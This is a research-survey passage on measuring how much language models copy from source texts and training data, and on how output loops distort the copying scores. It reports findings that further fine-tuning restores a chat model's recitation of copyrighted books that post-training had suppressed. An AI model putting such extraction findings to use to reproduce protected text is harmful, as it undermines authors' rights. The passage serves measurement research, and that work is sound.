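In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested how often models recite copyrighted novels. They gave each model about 200 words from one of 16 books, asked it to continue the passage, and compared the continuation with the book's next 50 words. A continuation counted as copied if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.8. To keep the comparison fair, they included an instruction and worked examples in the prompts for both base and tuned models.

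| Model | Base version | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.1% (four versions) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.4% | 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.0% (three versions) |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.5% | 0.2% |

Loops in the base models are a poor explanation for these drops. The target is one fixed passage, and each of its words can match only once. A long loop might match a few common words in the right order, but nowhere near 80% of the passage. A base model that loops therefore fails the test, so if the base versions looped more, they had probably memorized more of the books than the figures indicate.

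A decoding rule alone produced almost the same drop. Rejecting any token that would complete an n-gram from the protected books cut the base Llama-3-70B's literal copying rate from 10.5% to 0.6%. With the rule, its stories reused plot events from the novels in 7.2% of cases, about as often as without it (6.9%), whereas the tuned version did so in only 1.2%. The literal copying score alone would not have shown this difference between the decoding rule and post-training.

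*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base Llama-3.1-8B with two stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The first stage is supervised tuning, and the second is the full recipe, which adds preference training and reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base | Supervised tuning | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a web page as in the original | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
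| Continues a book as in the original | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Stories: 11-grams found in web-scale text | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| Poems: the same | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Speeches: the same | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Gives a famous text on request | 26.5% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

The first two tests have a fixed target of 32 or 50 tokens and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, so a loop can't inflate their scores either. The score on the three writing tests is the share of 11-grams in the output that also occur in the Pile, so every repeat raises or lowers it. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, settings at which a model can get stuck in a loop. A loop would make a base model seem more original than it was if it repeated a sentence of the model's own, and less original if it repeated a stock phrase from the web.

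Supervised tuning raised the score for stories and speeches and lowered it for poems. The three tuned scores average 16.7%, but the paper's summary table gives 15.0%, so tuning lowered the base model's average of 17.3% by either 0.6 or 2.3 points. The choice of n also affects the scores. With 5-grams, the three models scored 99.0%, 98.5% and 97.4% for stories, because almost any five-word phrase occurs somewhere in a collection that large.

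In the last row of the table, the fully tuned model continued book passages word for word far less often than the base model, but it was slightly better at reciting a famous text when asked. Post-training evidently had more effect on when the model recites than on what it remembers.

### Counting each passage once

A loop can't inflate the score that Liu and colleagues used for recited books. They computed it in four steps:

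1. For each plot summary, the model writes 100 continuations at a temperature of 1.
2. A program finds every run of at least five words that also occurs anywhere in the book.
3. It removes the parts of these runs that overlap with the prompt, and discards what is left of a run if it has fewer than five words.
4. It marks the remaining words in the book and divides the number of marked words by the book's length.

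A word of the book is either marked or not, so writing a sentence thirteen times has the same effect as writing it once. Text repeated across outputs also counts only once. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts triggered the same excerpt.

The drawback is that the score adds up the results of 100 attempts. It measures how much of a book a researcher can get out of a model, which may be far more than a typical output contains. A loop still takes up space in which the model could have recited more of the book, but the other 99 attempts can make up for that.

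By this score, the ordinary chat version of GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, with no run longer than 26 words. After further training on Murakami's novels, the three commercial-scale models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. About three quarters of the reproduced words were in runs of only five to nine words, although the longest run exceeded 460 words.

Further training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on artificial stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real books restores a model's access to text it memorized in pretraining. Llama-3.1-405B also started reciting again, which fits this explanation. It even recited two French novels after further training on only English ones.

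So a chat model's low score can reflect a suppressed ability. The same may be true of copying from a supplied source, where a little extra training could bring back wording that the model learned to avoid in post-training. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues excluded matches with the prompt.

### Do loops explain overlap with the prompt?

Fang and colleagues measured copying from the prompt itself, using a score that counts every repeat. They gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems whose numbers were scattered through 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant description. All seven copied more as the prompt grew. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the share of 3-grams in the reasoning that matched the prompt rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Long matches were also common. With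 the longest prompts, 52.7% of the 10-grams in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning matched the prompt.

Outputs with more copying were also longer and more often wrong. When fewer than 40% of DeepSeek-V3.2's 10-grams matched the prompt, it solved 55% to 64% of the problems and used about 21,000 tokens. At higher overlap, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Two Qwen3.5 models solved no problems at the highest overlap, and most of their high-overlap outputs stopped only because they reached the token limit.

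A model would produce this pattern of long, wrong and heavily matching outputs if it looped on a sentence from its prompt, but also if it transcribed the prompt from beginning to end. An output of 58,000 tokens is shorter than one complete copy of a 64,000-token prompt, so its length doesn't prove that anything was repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 also became less accurate as overlap increased, yet its reasoning didn't get longer, which is hard to reconcile with loops that run to the limit. Loops probably explain some of the most extreme outputs, including the one with 97.6% overlap, which shows both looping and transcription, but they are unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

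One more number would help to distinguish the two:

copies per source token = matching tokens in the output / different source tokens they match

Copying a passage once gives a ratio of 1. The base model in the 400-token example, which loops on its copied sentence, gives 325 / 25 = 13. The ratio is harder to interpret when the source itself repeats, as a list of recurring made-up words does.

A score that is a share of the output can also mislead about how much text a model copies. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3.5 model's 3-gram overlap on one set of long-document questions from 24.9% to 27.2%, but its reasoning shrank from 5,657 to 4,677 tokens. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,410 matching 3-grams before training and 1,270 after it, so the trained model probably copied less text. On another test, rewarding overlap with the relevant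 passages raised the score by only 0.9 points compared with ordinary training, but the reasoning doubled in length, and so did the estimated number of matches.

### Scores that include the model's own text

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) counted an n-gram as a duplicate if it occurred in the training data, in the prompt or in what the model had already written. Under this rule, a loop counts as copying even if the repeated sentence isn't in the training data. Their results hardly changed when they counted only matches with the training data. However, they normally sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues had found loops in fewer than 1% of GPT-2's outputs with that method. The two ways of counting could differ much more under greedy decoding.

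McCoy and colleagues also used a score that limits how much a very long match can raise the average. For each word, they found the shortest n-gram ending in that word that hadn't occurred before, and recorded its length. A word deep inside a loop could have a value in the hundreds, but they capped each value at 5 before averaging. Human web text scored 4.47, so even an output that looped from start to finish couldn't score much higher. They intended the cap for training passages of 100 words or more that models reproduced in full, but it also limits the effect of loops. However, it makes a six-word quotation count as much per word as a 600-word one.

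| Score | Loop on a matching sentence | Loop on a sentence of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the next words of a text (*COPYBENCH*; snippets in *ParaPO*) | counts once at most | lowers the score |
| 11-gram overlap with web text (*ParaPO*) | raises the score with every repeat | lowers it with every repeat |
| Overlap with the prompt (Fang and colleagues) | raises the score with every repeat | lowers it with every repeat |
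| Share of a book recited (Liu and colleagues) | counts once | adds nothing |
| Duplication of training data or context (McCoy and colleagues) | raises the score, up to a cap in one version | raises the score, up to a cap in one version |

### Whether loops should count

A researcher could reasonably leave loops in. They are part of the model's behaviour under the chosen settings, and someone who runs a base model with greedy decoding will receive all thirteen copies. Removing them means scoring a text that no model produced. It also requires thresholds, which a researcher could adjust, even unconsciously, until the result looks right. A loop on a source sentence may also be a sign of a strong tendency to copy, since induction heads seem to contribute to both looping and copying.

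The argument against counting the repeats is that they give little evidence of how the model used the source. The first copy shows that the model took a sentence from the article. By the third copy, the model's own output contains enough copies to keep the loop going, as in Mahaut and Franzon's induced loops. The number of copies then depends mainly on the length limit. With a limit of 800 tokens, the base model in the 400-token example would score 91% instead of 81%, although it would have used the source in the same way.

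Whether to count the repeats should depend on the purpose of the study. A company that wants to know how much of its users' text will be copied should count them all. A study of whether post-training changed how a model uses a source should leave them out, because the length-limit argument seems decisive there. It should still count the first copy, which is genuine reuse, and report the loop rate next to the score so that readers can see how much text the researcher removed.

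The measurement below combines parts that the studies above and earlier studies used for other purposes. Nobody appears to have applied the full measurement to a base model and its chat version.

### Detecting loops and removing the repeats

A study first needs a written rule for what counts as a loop, preferably fixed before anyone sees the scores. Chen and Wang designed their rule, which requires a passage to occur five times in a row, for outputs of up to 3,000 tokens. A 100-token paragraph could occur three times in a row and fill most of a 400-token essay without meeting that rule. For short outputs, a better rule would require only two consecutive occurrences and keep Chen and Wang's minimum total length of 60 tokens.

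A looser rule produces more false alarms, as it did for QwQ-32B. A researcher can check for false alarms by reading a sample of the detected loops from each model, and for missed loops by reading a sample of the outputs in which the program found none. Any rule based on identical text will miss inexact loops like GPT-2's crustacean legs. Reporting results under both a strict and a loose rule at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

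The program then computes the score twice, once on the full output and once after deleting all but the first copy of the text in each loop. It must delete the repeats from the total length as well as from the matches. Otherwise, a loop of the model's own text would still lower the score.

Removing the repeats corrects the copying score but can't recover what the model would have written in their place. The share of the source that reappears in the output, calculated as in Liu and colleagues' last step, shows this loss. In the 400-token example, the base model has the higher copying score without the repeats, but it reuses only 25 source tokens, against up to 80 for the post-trained model, because it stopped writing anything new.

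### Comparing the same stretch of text

Models may copy different amounts at the beginning and end of an essay. If so, scoring 100 tokens from one model and 400 from the other would mix the effect of position with the effect of training. The simplest fix is to score both outputs up to the same token, for example the 200th, and to repeat the comparison at several lengths.

Loops make this harder because the obvious place to cut a looping output is where the loop begins, which isn't random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models copy equally: both copy 40% of their tokens from the first half of the sources and 10% from the second half. The chat model always writes 400 tokens. The base model also writes 400 tokens for the second half of the sources, but for the first half it starts looping after 50.

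| Method | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Discard every looping output | 10% | 25% |
| Cut at the loop and pool all tokens | 13% | 25% |
| Cut at the loop and average over outputs | 25% | 25% |
| Cut both outputs for a source at the same token, then average over sources | 25% | 25% |

The first two methods make the base model appear to copy about half as much as the chat model. They give most of the weight to the easier sources, on which the base model kept writing. Averaging over outputs weights every source equally, but still compares the base model's first 50 tokens with all 400 of the chat model's. The last method also compares the models at the same positions in the text, and is the safest of the four.

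Some selection bias remains even after the outputs are cut. For sources on which the base model loops, the comparison includes only the openings of the outputs, and a 50-token opening gives a very imprecise copying rate. If quoting a source sentence tends to start a loop, the cut also removes the text in which the base model might have quoted most. A researcher can check for this bias by comparing the chat model's copying rate on sources where the base model loops with its rate on the other sources. If the rate is much higher on the first group, the shortened outputs are a biased sample of the task.

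### Chance, memory and the prompt

Two texts on the same subject share some phrases even if neither writer has seen the other's work. A program can estimate how many by comparing each output with a document that the model didn't receive.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline in a study of how language models write research papers. Each model wrote a full paper from the title and abstract of a real one. To check whether the models were reciting the originals, the researchers looked for 13-word runs in the outputs that also occurred in the body of the original but not in its abstract. They repeated the comparison with a different paper from the same collection. The outputs shared almost no runs with the originals and none with the other papers.

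Text copied from a prompt can be mistaken for recitation, as a minor result from Zamaraeva and colleagues shows. They tested Tülu 3 after each of its three stages of post-training. For originals from 2019, the share of matching runs was 0.52% after supervised tuning, 0.13% after preference training and 0.10% after reinforcement learning. They think the first figure probably comes from near-copies of the abstract in the prompt, so the drop may not reflect a decline in recitation. The originals' PDF text had different line breaks and hyphens, so the program didn't recognize all of the abstract's wording. In a paper of about 1,300 words, 0.52% amounts to a single shared passage of about 19 words. A study of source reuse should therefore clean the source and the outputs in the same way before comparing them.

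The unrelated document should resemble the source in subject and form. A recipe would be a poor baseline for a news article about a court case, because it lacks the phrases that court reports share. Subtracting the baseline removes most chance matches, but a loop can distort the baseline too if the looped sentence contains a stock phrase, so it is best to remove the repeats first.

An unrelated document also can't show whether a model recited a well-known source from memory. Having both models write on the same subject without the source gives an estimate of how much of it they produce from memory. Sources published after both models' training data ends avoid most of the problem, unless they quote older text.

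A human baseline would also show how much copying is normal. McCoy and colleagues compared their models' output with the human text that followed each prompt. The models reused short phrases more often than people did, but reused runs of more than six words less often. A baseline for essays written from an article would require people to write from the same articles under the same instructions.

### Varying the penalty and the temperature

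The first run should use a temperature of 1, with no repetition penalty, n-gram blocking or top-p limit. Of the settings that don't discourage the base model from using the source's words, these will probably make it loop least. But sampling may cut some quotations short, and the results apply only to these settings. The next step is to run both models at temperature 0, and then to repeat all the runs with a repetition penalty. The invented scores below, from full outputs, show what this design can reveal.

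| Setting | Base model | Chat model | Chat minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no penalty | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| Temperature 0, no penalty | 60% | 22% | −38 points |
| Temperature 1, penalty | 7% | 11% | +4 points |
| Temperature 0, penalty | 8% | 12% | +4 points |

A study using only the second setting would report that post-training greatly reduces copying, while one using only the fourth would report a slight increase. Comparing all four settings makes the causes easier to separate. At temperature 1, where loops are rare, the penalty shifts the gap by 9 points, so it must be suppressing the base model's quotations more than the chat model's. At temperature 0, the shift is 42 points, which suggests that the penalty is also removing loops. The loop rates and the scores without repeats can confirm this.

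With one output per source at temperature 0 and five at temperature 1, this design needs 24 outputs per source, or 2,400 for 100 sources. Testing each model with both prompts would double that. The design shows whether a conclusion holds when the settings change, but it doesn't make the penalty equally strong in both models. If the direction of the gap changes only when the penalty is on, the runs without it are better evidence about source use.

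### Measuring the tendency to copy without generating text

Teacher forcing avoids loops because the model writes nothing. The prompt contains the source and then an essay's opening, which stops partway through a sentence copied from the source. The researcher measures the probability the model gives the next word of that sentence. Temperature, penalties and output length don't affect the result, and both models read the same text.

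*ParaPO* includes a similar test for memorized text. It compares the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to 10,000 web documents before and after the model was trained to prefer paraphrases. Probability fell most for the texts that had been most probable before training, which were probably the memorized ones. The test showed a change in the model's preferences that didn't depend on any decoding method.

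A model can give the next word of a supplied source a high probability without copying it, because the word may be easy to guess or the model may have memorized the text in training. The researcher therefore repeats the test with an unrelated document in the source's place. Suppose the next word's probability is 60% with the source and 20% without it in the base model, and 90% and 45% in the chat model. The source triples the probability in the base model but only doubles it in the chat model, where tripling is impossible because 45% would have to rise above 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and they increase sixfold in the base model and about elevenfold in the chat model. A study should choose one of the two measures in advance. Odds seem the better choice because chat models often start from higher probabilities.

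Post-training could make a model less likely to begin a quotation without making it less likely to continue one. The test should therefore measure copying both at the start of a sentence and after the first ten words have been copied.

Small differences in these probabilities can have large effects on the finished text. If every token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 90%, sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the sentence 12% of the time. At 80% per token, that falls to 1%. Greedy decoding copies the whole sentence in both cases. Teacher forcing therefore can't predict how much source text a reader would find in the outputs. It also requires access to the models' probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. Finally, neither model wrote the fixed essay, and a chat model may rarely get as far as the middle of a source sentence on its own, however likely it would be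 to finish one.
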